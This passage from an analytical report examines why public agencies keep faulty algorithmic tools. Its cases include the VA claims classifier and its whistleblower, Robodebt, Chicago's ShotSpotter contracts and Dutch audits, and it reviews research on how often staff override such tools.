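Surveys give some support both to Hirschman and to the opposite view, that loyal staff protect their employer. Mark Somers and Jose Casal (1994) surveyed about 600 management accountants and found that those moderately attached to their employer were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing than those with the weakest or strongest attachment. Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell (2010) found that employees who both identified strongly with their organisation and believed in returning favours were more willing to act unethically on its behalf, for example by hiding damaging information from the public.

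These surveys mostly recorded what people said they would do. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples with nearly 19,000 people and found that personal and workplace characteristics predicted stated willingness to blow the whistle better than they predicted actual whistleblowing. An agency therefore cannot assume that its most devoted staff will tell it about a bad tool. Caseworkers may also be more loyal to their clients or their profession than to the agency, and most of these surveys did not distinguish loyalty to the agency from these other loyalties.

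### The claims tool at Veterans Affairs

The best-documented case of an insider who warned about a machine-learning tool and brought data comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). VA receives more than 1.5 million claims a year for disability compensation and pensions. Veterans describe their conditions in their own words, and a person or a program has to match each description to one of VA's categories before work on the claim can begin. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Using machine learning to deliver veterans’ benefits faster* describes how a fellow, a technologist whom the programme places in a federal agency, worked with VA's technology office to automate this step. If a veteran wrote "ringing in my ears", the tool would classify the claim as hearing loss.

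VA built the tool itself, so there was no supplier and no purchase to defend, but officials had praised it in public. In a talk reported by Federal News Network, apparently from 2020, Zachary Goldfine, VA's deputy chief technology officer for benefits, said the number of successfully automated claims had tripled almost overnight and the tool had saved VA millions of dollars. According to Presidential Innovation Fellows, it had processed over 400,000 claims without human help and saved $1.5m in labour, or just under $4 a claim. The share of claims that entered the system without manual work had risen from 6.9% in June 2019 to 40.5% a year later. In October 2020 VA's technology office took on more fellows to extend this work.

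Babatunde Oguntade joined VA as a fellow that month to help cut waiting times. Santiago (2026) describes what followed in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, drawing on a ruling of 22 September 2026 by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The tool, by then known as CAAPI, was supposed to take three to five days off each decision. Oguntade concluded from a first set of data that it was making wrong predictions and that the claimed gains "were not tethered to the truth", and he told his supervisor in March 2021. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool was slowing them down by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated submissions.

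VA approved a blog post about the problems. Santiago dates the post to April 2021. A version dated 14 June is on a government website as *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021), by the General Services Administration (GSA). It compares claims that entered the system through the tool with claims that came in by other means, using records from January 2020 to January 2021.

| Average per claim | Through the tool | By other means |
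|---|---|---|
| Days from receipt to entry in the claims system | 3.59 | 3.77 |
| Days from receipt to closure after a decision | 88.2 | 83.0 |
| Conditions listed by the veteran | 9 | 11 |
| Offices that handled the claim | 3 | 2 |

The tool got claims into the system a few hours sooner, but the claims took 5.2 days longer overall. VA's published successes and Oguntade's figures could both be right, because VA's successes concerned intake, where the tool did save work, while Oguntade measured how long veterans waited for a decision.

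His analysis also cast doubt on the time savings originally promised. Using a statistical model of the claims that had not gone through the tool, he estimated that each day saved at intake shortened the whole process by 0.70 days. Intake took about 3.8 days, so even instant entry would have saved only about 2.6 days, less than the three to five that VA had hoped for.

With hundreds of thousands of claims, a gap of five days is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the tool caused the delay. Nobody assigned claims to the tool at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected how long they took. The tool's claims listed fewer conditions, which should have made them quicker, but they might have been harder in some other respect. The data also left out claims that were still open at the end of the period. And if the tool took 40% of the work away from the people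 who sorted claims by hand, it may have shortened the queue for everyone else's claims too, a benefit the comparison would miss.

According to Santiago's account of the ruling, VA then repackaged and relaunched CAAPI without changing its classifier. In May, Oguntade took his concerns to the chief technology officer. By July, VA had withdrawn the tool on the grounds that the underlying model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending Oguntade's contract. VA removed him on 7 July 2021, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

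Most of this remains allegation. Oguntade appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, and the board dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction. The opposing party in the Federal Circuit case, *Oguntade v. MSPB*, was therefore the board, not VA. The judges had to decide only whether his allegations of gross mismanagement were serious and specific enough for the board to hear. They ruled that the allegations were, calling his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". They did not find that VA had mismanaged the tool or removed him because of his warnings. A concurring opinion cautioned that the ruling should not discourage VA from experimenting with ways to clear its backlog, but added that the agency "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

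The relaunch is the part that looks most like escalation. Officials had publicly credited the tool with large savings and recruited people to extend it, and they allegedly put the same classifier back into use after an insider had shown them that it was not working. But they also had an innocent reason to try, because the new system could have been better even with an unchanged classifier. Oguntade wrote in a post that version 2.0 would also label each claim at the start, which VA staff had been doing over many weeks, and that this "may speed up" processing.

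VA's withdrawal of the tool is hard to reconcile with escalation. VA dropped it about four months after the first warning, for a stated reason close to what Oguntade had been telling it. EuroBank's managers took far longer to change course, but VA had built its own tool and had no supplier's contract to break, which may have made withdrawal easier. If Oguntade's allegations are true, VA accepted his warning but still removed him. Colleagues who saw this would have had good reason to keep quiet about the next tool.

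VA has since returned to the same task with a newer AI classifier, which the contractor Nava describes in *Accelerating disability benefits for Veterans with AI-powered claim classification* (2026). Nava says VA had previously been unable to classify about 25% of the conditions that veterans submitted. Staff are still raising concerns about claims software. Robles (2026) reports in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski said some employees had found claims-processing technologies producing incorrect information.

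### Objections to Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated data matching with fixed rules, not machine learning. It compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income that people had declared while on benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

An invented example shows why this went wrong. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly declaring no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the system calculates a debt she does not owe.

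The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers and policy staff in the Department of Social Services advised the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary, and the government expected the scheme to save more than A$1bn.

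Front-line staff objected once the system was running. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell. She warned that the system was raising debts people did not owe, and that staff no longer carried out checks that would have caught the errors. By ignoring the rule against going over the boss's head, Taylor bypassed four layers of management. Senior officials replied to her, but the department kept averaging people's incomes, much as research on the deaf effect would predict.

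Other warnings carried more legal weight. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the point. The government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended that year. In 2018 a law firm advised the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, and officials did not have it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it had no legal basis.

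The officials' motives probably changed over these five years. In 2014 and 2015 the scheme was not yet running, so escalating commitment to it cannot explain why they set aside the first legal advice. The savings that ministers wanted can explain it, and the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised how far public servants had gone to oblige those ministers. By 2017 the savings were in the budget and ministers had defended the scheme in public, so officials could also have been worried about reputation. By 2018 they also had reason to fear a large legal liability. The government eventually had to refund or cancel about A$1.7bn in debts.

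Although that liability came from past decisions, the refunds were a future cost rather than a sunk one, and officials could put them off by not admitting that the scheme was unlawful. This gave them a selfish reason to continue even if they felt no attachment to the scheme. Unlike the price of a tool, which is fixed once the agency has paid it, the amount the government would owe if it stopped grew with every new debt notice. The longer it ignored staff, the more reason it had to keep ignoring them.

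Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that senior officials can disregard accurate warnings from their own staff, but only weak evidence that they do so because of what they have already spent. The software was a small part of what was at stake, and a government that had got it for free would have faced much the same budget and the same refunds.

### The Dutch memo

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay the full benefit because of a small error. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid €500 of her own share might owe all €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check.

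In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, wrote an internal memo about one group of about 300 parents whose benefits the authority had stopped because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had just ruled against the authority in one of these parents' cases. Palmen concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents.

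Palmen's managers did not follow her advice, and she lost her role in the matter. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, also criticised the treatment of these families and called for compensation. The government did not start paying it until late 2019. Parliament learned of Palmen's memo only in October 2020, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

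The memo was about the treatment of a group of parents whom investigators had picked out through their childminding agency, rather than the risk model, so the case is evidence about dissent and only indirectly about AI. The authority stood to lose a policy of strict enforcement, not something it had bought. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a fraud scandal in 2013, and the government expected the extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself by recovering money. That gave the unit doing the work an obvious reason to resist giving money back.

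Legal exposure also explains the response well. If the authority had compensated 300 parents because it had acted wrongly, thousands of others it had treated the same way could have asked for compensation too. The one point in favour of the commitment explanation is that the officials who received the memo belonged to the organisation that had chosen this approach and defended it in court. Better evidence would come from comparing how managers who had designed the approach and managers who had arrived later reacted to the same advice.

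In December 2024 Palmen joined the government as the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents, an unusual outcome for an insider who had been ignored.

### Warnings that leave no record

These three cases are known because something went badly wrong. Oguntade's analysis became part of a court ruling because VA removed him. If his managers had withdrawn the tool and kept him on, there would have been no appeal and probably no news story. Public inquiries into scandals revealed Taylor's email and Palmen's memo.

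This could make bad responses look far more common than they are. Suppose staff give 1,000 warnings about AI tools, and managers handle 900 well and 100 badly. If the public hears about 1% of the good responses and 30% of the bad ones, it learns of nine good responses and 30 bad ones. About 77% of the publicly known responses would be bad, compared with 10% of all responses.

Surveys avoid some of this problem because they also reach people whose warnings never became news. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which dismissed Oguntade's appeal, surveyed federal employees in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed others knew they had done so said they had experienced reprisals or threats of them. That is high enough to deter a cautious colleague, but about two-thirds reported neither. The surveys covered wrongdoing in general, and a complaint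 about a faulty classifier may provoke less anger than an accusation of theft.

However, the documented cases overstate how often staff speak up, because a caseworker who notices a fault and tells nobody leaves no email for an inquiry to find. Researchers could estimate how many faults go unreported by asking all of a tool's users, in confidence, which faults they had noticed, and comparing their answers with the agency's fault records. A wider gap in offices where the manager had chosen the tool would be more direct evidence for the commitment explanation than any of these three cases.

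## Why contracts continue after bad results

An executive who could suspend the tool may believe the benefits officer's warning and still renew the contract, and she may be right to. Leaving a tool also costs money, so an agency can be better off keeping one it regrets buying. To an outsider, this rational lock-in looks much like escalation of commitment. Telling them apart requires figures on what the tool achieves and what leaving would cost, but auditors have repeatedly found agencies that did not know what their tools achieved.

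### What a renewal decision should count

In an invented example, an agency has spent £4m on a tool that costs £1m a year to run and yields £0.8m a year in benefits, with three years left on the contract. The £4m is a sunk cost, so it should not affect whether the agency continues. Continuing would lose 3 × (£1m − £0.8m) = £0.6m. If leaving costs £0.5m, the agency should stop, because that is £0.1m cheaper. If leaving costs £0.7m, it should continue, although the tool loses money every year.

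The case for continuing depends on the cost of leaving disappearing after three years. A penalty for ending the contract early would disappear, but an agency has to move its data and retrain its staff whenever it leaves. If those tasks account for the whole £0.7m, staying for three years and then leaving costs £1.3m, compared with £0.7m for leaving now. A manager who considered only the next three-year term would still renew every time, because staying costs £0.6m and leaving costs £0.7m. After three terms, the agency would have lost £1.8m and would still have to pay £0.7m to leave.

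Switching costs are a good reason for an agency to keep a contract for a while if those costs are about to fall, or if the agency is using the time to reduce them. Renewing indefinitely because of them is hard to justify unless the agency has grounds to expect a better tool.

### How leaving becomes expensive

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how these costs build up. The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024, mostly in IT and innovation departments. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, so the sample leans towards large cities, and they did not interview suppliers.

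Data can make it hard for a city to leave its supplier. An agency whose records are in the supplier's format has to convert them before another system can read them, and the agency may not even have the records. Three interviewees described suppliers that refused to hand over data they had collected on the city's employees or residents.

AI is even harder to drop when it is bundled with other software. Suppliers often add it to a product the city already uses, under a contract it has already signed. Six interviewees had struggled to switch off AI features in software that their city depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its AI notetaker made staff uncomfortable, but a video-call service is much easier to replace than a case-management system.

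Contracts seldom helped cities when a tool gave bad results, because cities had to sign them before they could try the system properly and often did not renegotiate them afterwards. Three interviewees came to regret their terms only after the tool had caused harm. One city struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract limited it to five support calls. If a contract has no terms for leaving, the agency must negotiate the return of its data with a company that has no reason to hurry.

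Cities have the most leverage before they sign a contract. One IT director, whose city required an AI review before any purchase, turned down a supplier that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards.

An agency can remain tied to a supplier after the contract has run out. In *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the Dutch national auditor answers questions about irregular IT spending from parliament's digital affairs committee (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken). Logius, which runs shared digital services for the government, had €80.5m of irregular spending on contracts that had expired years earlier. Extending them broke procurement rules, but Logius needed to do so to keep services running, including DigiD, the login that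 residents use for public services. This is a clear case of lock-in, although it involves ordinary IT rather than AI.

### Losing the people who could do the work by hand

The largest cost of dropping a tool may be replacing the staff whose posts the agency cut to achieve the promised savings, and that cost does not appear in the contract. Suppose 40 people in an office could assess cases by hand when the tool arrived, and each year a fifth of those remaining leave and nobody is trained to replace them. After five years 13 are left, and the agency would have to find and train 27 more to drop the tool.

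Returning to manual work can be hard even for an agency that has kept its staff. Since July 2021, Queensland has used roadside cameras with image recognition to spot drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the AI cut the number of cases needing human review by 98%. Without the AI, the state would need 50 times as much human checking to review the same photographs. It could instead photograph fewer drivers, but would catch fewer offenders.

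Staff shortages that a tool did not cause can also make it seem indispensable. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about software agents on the department's networks, not decisions about benefits, and wanted them to have minimal privileges and be continuously monitored. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop. But if an agency cuts staff for budgetary reasons and then uses AI to fill the gap, it becomes locked in even if nobody felt attached to the purchase.

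Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress told the same audience that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment". An agency that pays by the month has little money sunk in a tool, but leaving can still be expensive if the agency has rebuilt its work around the tool and let its experienced staff go.

Overrides probably also fall when staff who have worked without the tool leave, because recruits who have only worked with it have little to compare its output with.

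### ShotSpotter in Chicago

Chicago Mayor Rahm Emanuel signed the city's first contract for ShotSpotter in 2018, for $33m over three years. The system uses acoustic sensors and software to identify and locate suspected gunshots, then alerts the police. According to WTTW News' *Chicago Taxpayers to Spend an Additional $4.2M* (2024), Emanuel based the contract on a deal the vendor had already made with Louisville, Kentucky. Johnson and colleagues found that cities that adopt another government's contract often do not renegotiate its terms.

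Chicago extended its ShotSpotter contract to August 2023 in December 2020, eight months before it was due to end. *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), published by the city's Office of Inspector General eight months after the extension, covers the 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 that dispatchers passed to the police as probable gunshots. Of these, 41,830 had a recorded outcome. Police found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The records linked 1,056 alerts (2.1%) to a documented stop of a suspect by a shared record number, and a keyword search found another 1,366 stops that might have followed from an alert.

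These figures don't measure accuracy, since someone may have fired a gun and left nothing for officers to find. Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general for public safety, said the study was about "operational value". According to the study, if missing records explained the low numbers, the police department's record-keeping was preventing any meaningful analysis. Whether the alerts seldom produced evidence or the records were too poor to show that they did, the city had extended the contract without good evidence of a benefit. Police responded to every alert in the study, so there were no overrides to count.

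The contract continued after the audit. Mayor Lori Lightfoot, Emanuel's successor, agreed a further extension worth $10.2m. Brandon Johnson, who had promised during his campaign to drop the system, carried out that extension after taking office in 2023. In February 2024 his office announced that the city would not renew the contract and would switch the system off in September (City of Chicago, 2024). The city then needed more time, and signed a new extension hours before it would have lost access.

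The final extension cost $8.6m for about nine months, according to WTTW News, compared with about $5.7m for the previous nine. The new rate was $73,500 per square mile, 13% above the original annual fee. At that rate, the 117.5 square miles in the original contract would cost $8.6m, so the city seems to have paid a full year's fee for nine months of service. By the end of the extension, the city would have spent more than $53m since 2018 on the system, though the mayor said he "didn't see enough evidence that there was a benefit".

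Many people in Chicago wanted to keep ShotSpotter. The police superintendent opposed the mayor's decision to end its use. The 8th District Police Council's *Public Comment on the Future of ShotSpotter* (2024) asked for an extension because the city was losing officers and replacing the system would be a "multi-year challenge". South Side Weekly found from the documents of a working group of officials, activists and others that the group had recommended continuing the contract until an alternative was ready. One member had said of the system's accuracy that "we just do not know". Police Magazine's *Mayor Ends Chicago’s Use of ShotSpotter* (2024) reports that aldermen voted by a large majority for an ordinance that would have let the city keep the system, but the mayor vetoed it. Regular alerts stopped in September 2024.

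Support for gunshot detection in Chicago has outlasted the city's contract. Homicides fell by about 29% in 2025, the first full year without the system, and by about 32% in the 12 neighbourhoods that once had sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Homicides rise and fall for many reasons, so these figures cannot show what the system achieved, but the city did not see the surge in killings that some had feared. Voters still backed a return to gunshot detection by a wide margin in a November 2026 referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026) reports that later that month the City Council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay.

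The city had planned to test technology in six police districts before making a long-term investment, partly to check suppliers' claims independently. The December 2020 extension reversed that sensible order.

### Audits of Dutch algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements covering matters such as performance, bias, privacy and security. Three passed (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The Court chose the nine through a risk analysis, so the failure rate does not apply to Dutch government algorithms in general.

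Two of the organisations that failed had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. Without such a check, an office has no measure of accuracy to use when deciding whether to continue. But the Court warned that switching off an algorithm has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

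A larger survey two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), collected information from 70 organisations about 433 AI systems they were using or had used. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the systems were meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand. NL Times (2024) gives the figure as 42 of 120 systems and adds that the organisations judged most of the rest to be performing as well as expected or better.

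The same survey contains some of the best evidence against escalation. The organisations had stopped using 141 systems, and they said 82 of these (58%) had performed as expected or better. They ended some because they lacked the capacity to develop them further. Organisations that abandon tools that met their expectations show little attachment to past investments. Many of the abandoned systems may have been experiments, though, which are easy to abandon because nobody has yet reorganised the work around them.

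The Court's latest audit, published in May 2026, covers iTrechter, a tool that the police have found hard to stop using. iTrechter analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras and reports a hit when a vehicle matches a profile of suspicious behaviour. Officers on the highway team decide from experience whether to act on a hit, so ignoring one amounts to an override. The audit, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (published under the Court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer), tested how well the police controlled 48 risks and found that they controlled most of them fully or partly.

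The police did not track how many of the highway team's hits officers followed up, or how many of those produced a result, so both the override rate and the benefit are unknown. The police told the Court that tools like iTrechter were very valuable. Each profile expires after a year at most, which forces a regular review, but the team has no record of results and so relies on experience to revise the profiles.

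The police have wanted to replace iTrechter for five years but have not managed to. The software is out of date and could fail beyond repair, so keeping it is increasingly risky.

### How missing measurements protect a purchase

To call a tool a failure, an agency has to compare its results with something, such as the error rate before the tool arrived. Suppose staff used to get 8% of decisions wrong and get 10% wrong with the tool. If the agency recorded only the second figure, it can report that 90% of its decisions are right, which sounds like success, without knowing that they have become worse. It will struggle to obtain the first figure later, because by then nobody works without the tool.

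The same result can support opposite verdicts on a tool. From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained internal documents in which the city had found the model 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If random checks found a problem with 10 of every 100 people, the model would find 15. A manager could present that as a large improvement, while an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance called it "essentially random guessing". Whether five more cases justify the model depends on its cost and on how investigations affect the 85 people with whom no problem is found. To make the answer hard to dispute, the city would have needed to decide beforehand how much improvement was enough.

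Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after about four years of use, because internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove. The city's code had included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the people flagged, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Bias may have been harder to explain away than weak accuracy because discrimination law set a standard that the city had not chosen.

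A standard gives less protection when it arrives after a system is already in use. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the transport department had governance arrangements for its phone-and-seatbelt cameras, but no department-wide arrangements to oversee the ethical risks of AI. The department replied that it had introduced the cameras before the state issued its AI policy. That is a fair defence of the original decision, but a weaker one now that the department has run the system for years. The 98% reduction in human review measures the work saved, not how often reviewers rejected a photograph that the AI had flagged or how many offences the AI missed.

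Johnson and colleagues found that suppliers often provided no performance evaluations once a tool was in use, though this does not prove that anyone was hiding a failure. One employee's department wanted to know whether its gunshot-detection system was still effective, but the supplier neither shared an evaluation nor explained how to do one, so staff had to invent their own measures. Four of the 19 interviewees described evaluating tools themselves, while seven thought that monitoring should be the supplier's job. Suppliers have a reason not to look for bad results, so a tool can go unevaluated when the city waits for the supplier to check it.

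A lack of evidence keeps a contract going only when critics have to prove that the tool doesn't work. Chicago's working group did not know how accurate ShotSpotter was and recommended keeping it for the time being, but the mayor saw too little evidence of a benefit and dropped it. If the tool's supporters had been required to show a benefit at each earlier renewal, the default would have been to end the contract.

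### Which renewals look like escalation

Renewing a contract is strictly escalation only if there was already evidence of failure. Few of the documented decisions are good examples by that standard.

| Decision | What the agency knew | Pressure to stay | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago extends ShotSpotter, December 2020 | Too little to show a benefit | Eight months left to look for alternatives | Unexamined renewal |
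| Chicago agrees a further extension, 2023 | A critical audit | Support from police and residents | Possible escalation |
| Chicago buys nine more months, February 2024 | The same audit, and the mayor wanted to leave | Hours until the service ended | Lock-in |
| Dutch police keep iTrechter | Nothing systematic about what hits achieved | Five years without a working replacement | Lock-in |

The 2023 extension is the strongest candidate for a psychological explanation. The audit had been public for well over a year, and Lightfoot's administration had already extended the contract once, so it had its own earlier decision to defend. But the later demand for a replacement counts against a purely psychological explanation. Voters and aldermen still wanted gunshot detection after the city had stopped paying and the company had begun removing its equipment, when there was no contract left to justify.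 Presumably they believed that it worked, or preferred an uncertain benefit to none.

Short extensions are easier to defend when the agency uses them to prepare its exit. In May 2026 Detroit's police asked for nine more months of ShotSpotter, at a cost of $2.06m, so they could compare bids from several suppliers, according to *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026). The police chief said ShotSpotter had been the only technology available when the city started using it. Another nine-month extension in 2027 will be harder to defend if Detroit still hasn't chosen a supplier.

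Earlier escalation can also cause lock-in. A manager determined to make a tool succeed may cut the staff who used to do the work, and her successor then finds it too expensive to end the contract. Renewal is rational for the successor only because of those cuts, which may not have been rational themselves.

How managers treat overrides also helps to tell the two apart. An agency that cannot afford to leave a poor tool has good reason to want its errors corrected. In the invented example, if corrective overrides raised the yearly benefit from £0.8m to £0.9m after allowing for staff time, three more years would lose £0.3m instead of £0.6m. Lock-in can explain why managers ignore proposals to scrap a tool, and why staff stop making them, but not why managers would punish someone for correcting a case. Managers who do so are probably protecting the tool's reputation or a staffing plan that leaves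 no time for checking.

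## What override records show and which explanations fit them

A manager who punishes staff for correcting a tool may be protecting a purchase, but staff could also stop correcting it without pressure from her if they trust it or are too busy to check it. Override records could help separate these explanations, because commitment to a purchase should produce a different pattern from the other two. Most published records show only how often staff override a tool, though a few also show whether they were right to. None compares the same tool before and after an organisation bought it.

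### Three untested predictions

If buying a tool suppresses overrides, they should fall after the organisation signs the contract, even if the tool is no more accurate than it was in the pilot. They should fall further where the tool cost more, or where the executive who sponsored it is still in post. They should also stay low after bad news, such as a critical audit, because managers would keep discouraging them to defend the purchase. No published study appears to have tested any of these predictions.

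The condition about accuracy matters because a supplier may fix faults between the pilot and the full launch. Suppose staff correct half of a tool's errors and wrongly change 1% of its right outputs. If the tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases during the pilot, staff override 59 outputs, of which 50 are errors and 9 are right. If the supplier then halves the errors, staff override about 35 outputs in the next 1,000 cases. Overrides have fallen by about two-fifths, although staff are just as willing to overrule the tool.

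The prediction about bad news is the most distinctive. In experiments, people who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to rely on it less, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Overrides should therefore rise when staff learn of a serious fault. If overrides stay flat, something is keeping staff from overriding the tool, though it need not be their managers' attachment to it.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

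Some of the best evidence on whether staff notice a tool's errors comes from a fault in the screening tool that Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline began using in August 2016. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, and staff then decide whether to send an investigator. If a child's predicted risk of going into care scores 18 or more, the screen shows a flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval if they decide not to investigate. After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced.

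De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff investigated 66% of flagged reports, overriding about a third of the tool's firmest recommendations. They investigated 57% of the reports flagged by mistake.

Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated reports they investigated in this range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

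In a second paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova controlled for the month, the type of allegation and the individual worker. They found little automation bias in how staff treated wrong scores, but a hint of it where a mistaken flag meant a supervisor had to approve an override. Such a flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. That estimate rests on only 41 reports and was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold, but it is what one would expect if needing approval makes overriding harder.

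The glitch did not affect reports at random, and the reports it underestimated were riskier, often in ways that staff could see for themselves. Staff could still look up the correct records, and many had done the job before the tool arrived. Missing data may also be easier to notice than a flaw in the model. The study therefore shows what experienced staff can do with good information, and a recruit who has only the score may not do as well.

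The county had commissioned the tool and defended it in public, yet its staff kept overruling it during the 17 months the researchers studied. This counts against the claim that buying a tool is enough to stop staff from overruling it. The county also disclosed the glitch and let outsiders study it, which managers determined to hide bad news would probably not have done. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of later years, when more of the staff would never have done the job without the tool.

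### Swedish caseworkers who overrule too much

Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to recommend whether a jobseeker should search independently or join a support programme. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so their caseworker was largely a matter of chance. Rambjer could therefore use differences in jobseekers' later employment to estimate the effect of the caseworkers' decisions.

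On average, caseworkers departed from 13.5% of recommendations, but the rate was 9.3% for recommendations to search independently and 53.7% for recommendations to join a programme. The second figure may overstate deliberate overrides. The data did not record every decision directly, so Rambjer often had to infer decisions from whether a programme had started within three months, and some people may not have started for reasons other than the caseworker's decision.

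At the average rate, these departures reduced jobseekers' full-time employment after six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with following the algorithm throughout. The estimated effect after 12 months was smaller and could have been zero. Only 20% of caseworkers were better than the algorithm at identifying people who would find work on their own. The algorithm itself was only modestly accurate, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly when random classification would have got 57% right.

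A caseworker might reasonably care about more than employment. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16% of immigrants and 7% of Swedish-born jobseekers, a wider gap than their prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap to 15% and 13%, mainly by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes, but employment among Swedish-born jobseekers fell. Caseworkers were also fairly good at overriding the algorithm to keep people out of job-search assistance when those people seemed likely to find work anyway. The people kept out for this reason found work more often than the average jobseeker.

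Rambjer's data do not show whether the agency's investment in the algorithm affected overrides, because every caseworker used the same tool. She cites an earlier randomised pilot in Switzerland, in which caseworkers largely ignored a similar tool's recommendations. The commitment explanation predicts frequent overrides in a pilot, but the two countries' tools and rules differed too much for the comparison to test it.

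### When overrides make decisions worse

Managers who override a hiring test also tend to do worse than the test. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced such a test for low-skilled service jobs. After the firms adopted the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired against its ranking had employees who left sooner. Applicants were not randomly assigned to managers, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than Rambjer's.

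Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) compared bail judges' overrides with an algorithm's predictions of pretrial misconduct. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

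Overrides can also be unfair. In a study Green cites, Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk score when the defendant was Black.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt where the AI was better. Evidence in favour of overrides may therefore become outdated as tools improve. For example, if staff catch 60% of a tool's errors and wrongly change 3% of its right outputs, their overrides help only while the tool is wrong in more than about 5% of cases.

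### A trial in which staff and tool did better together

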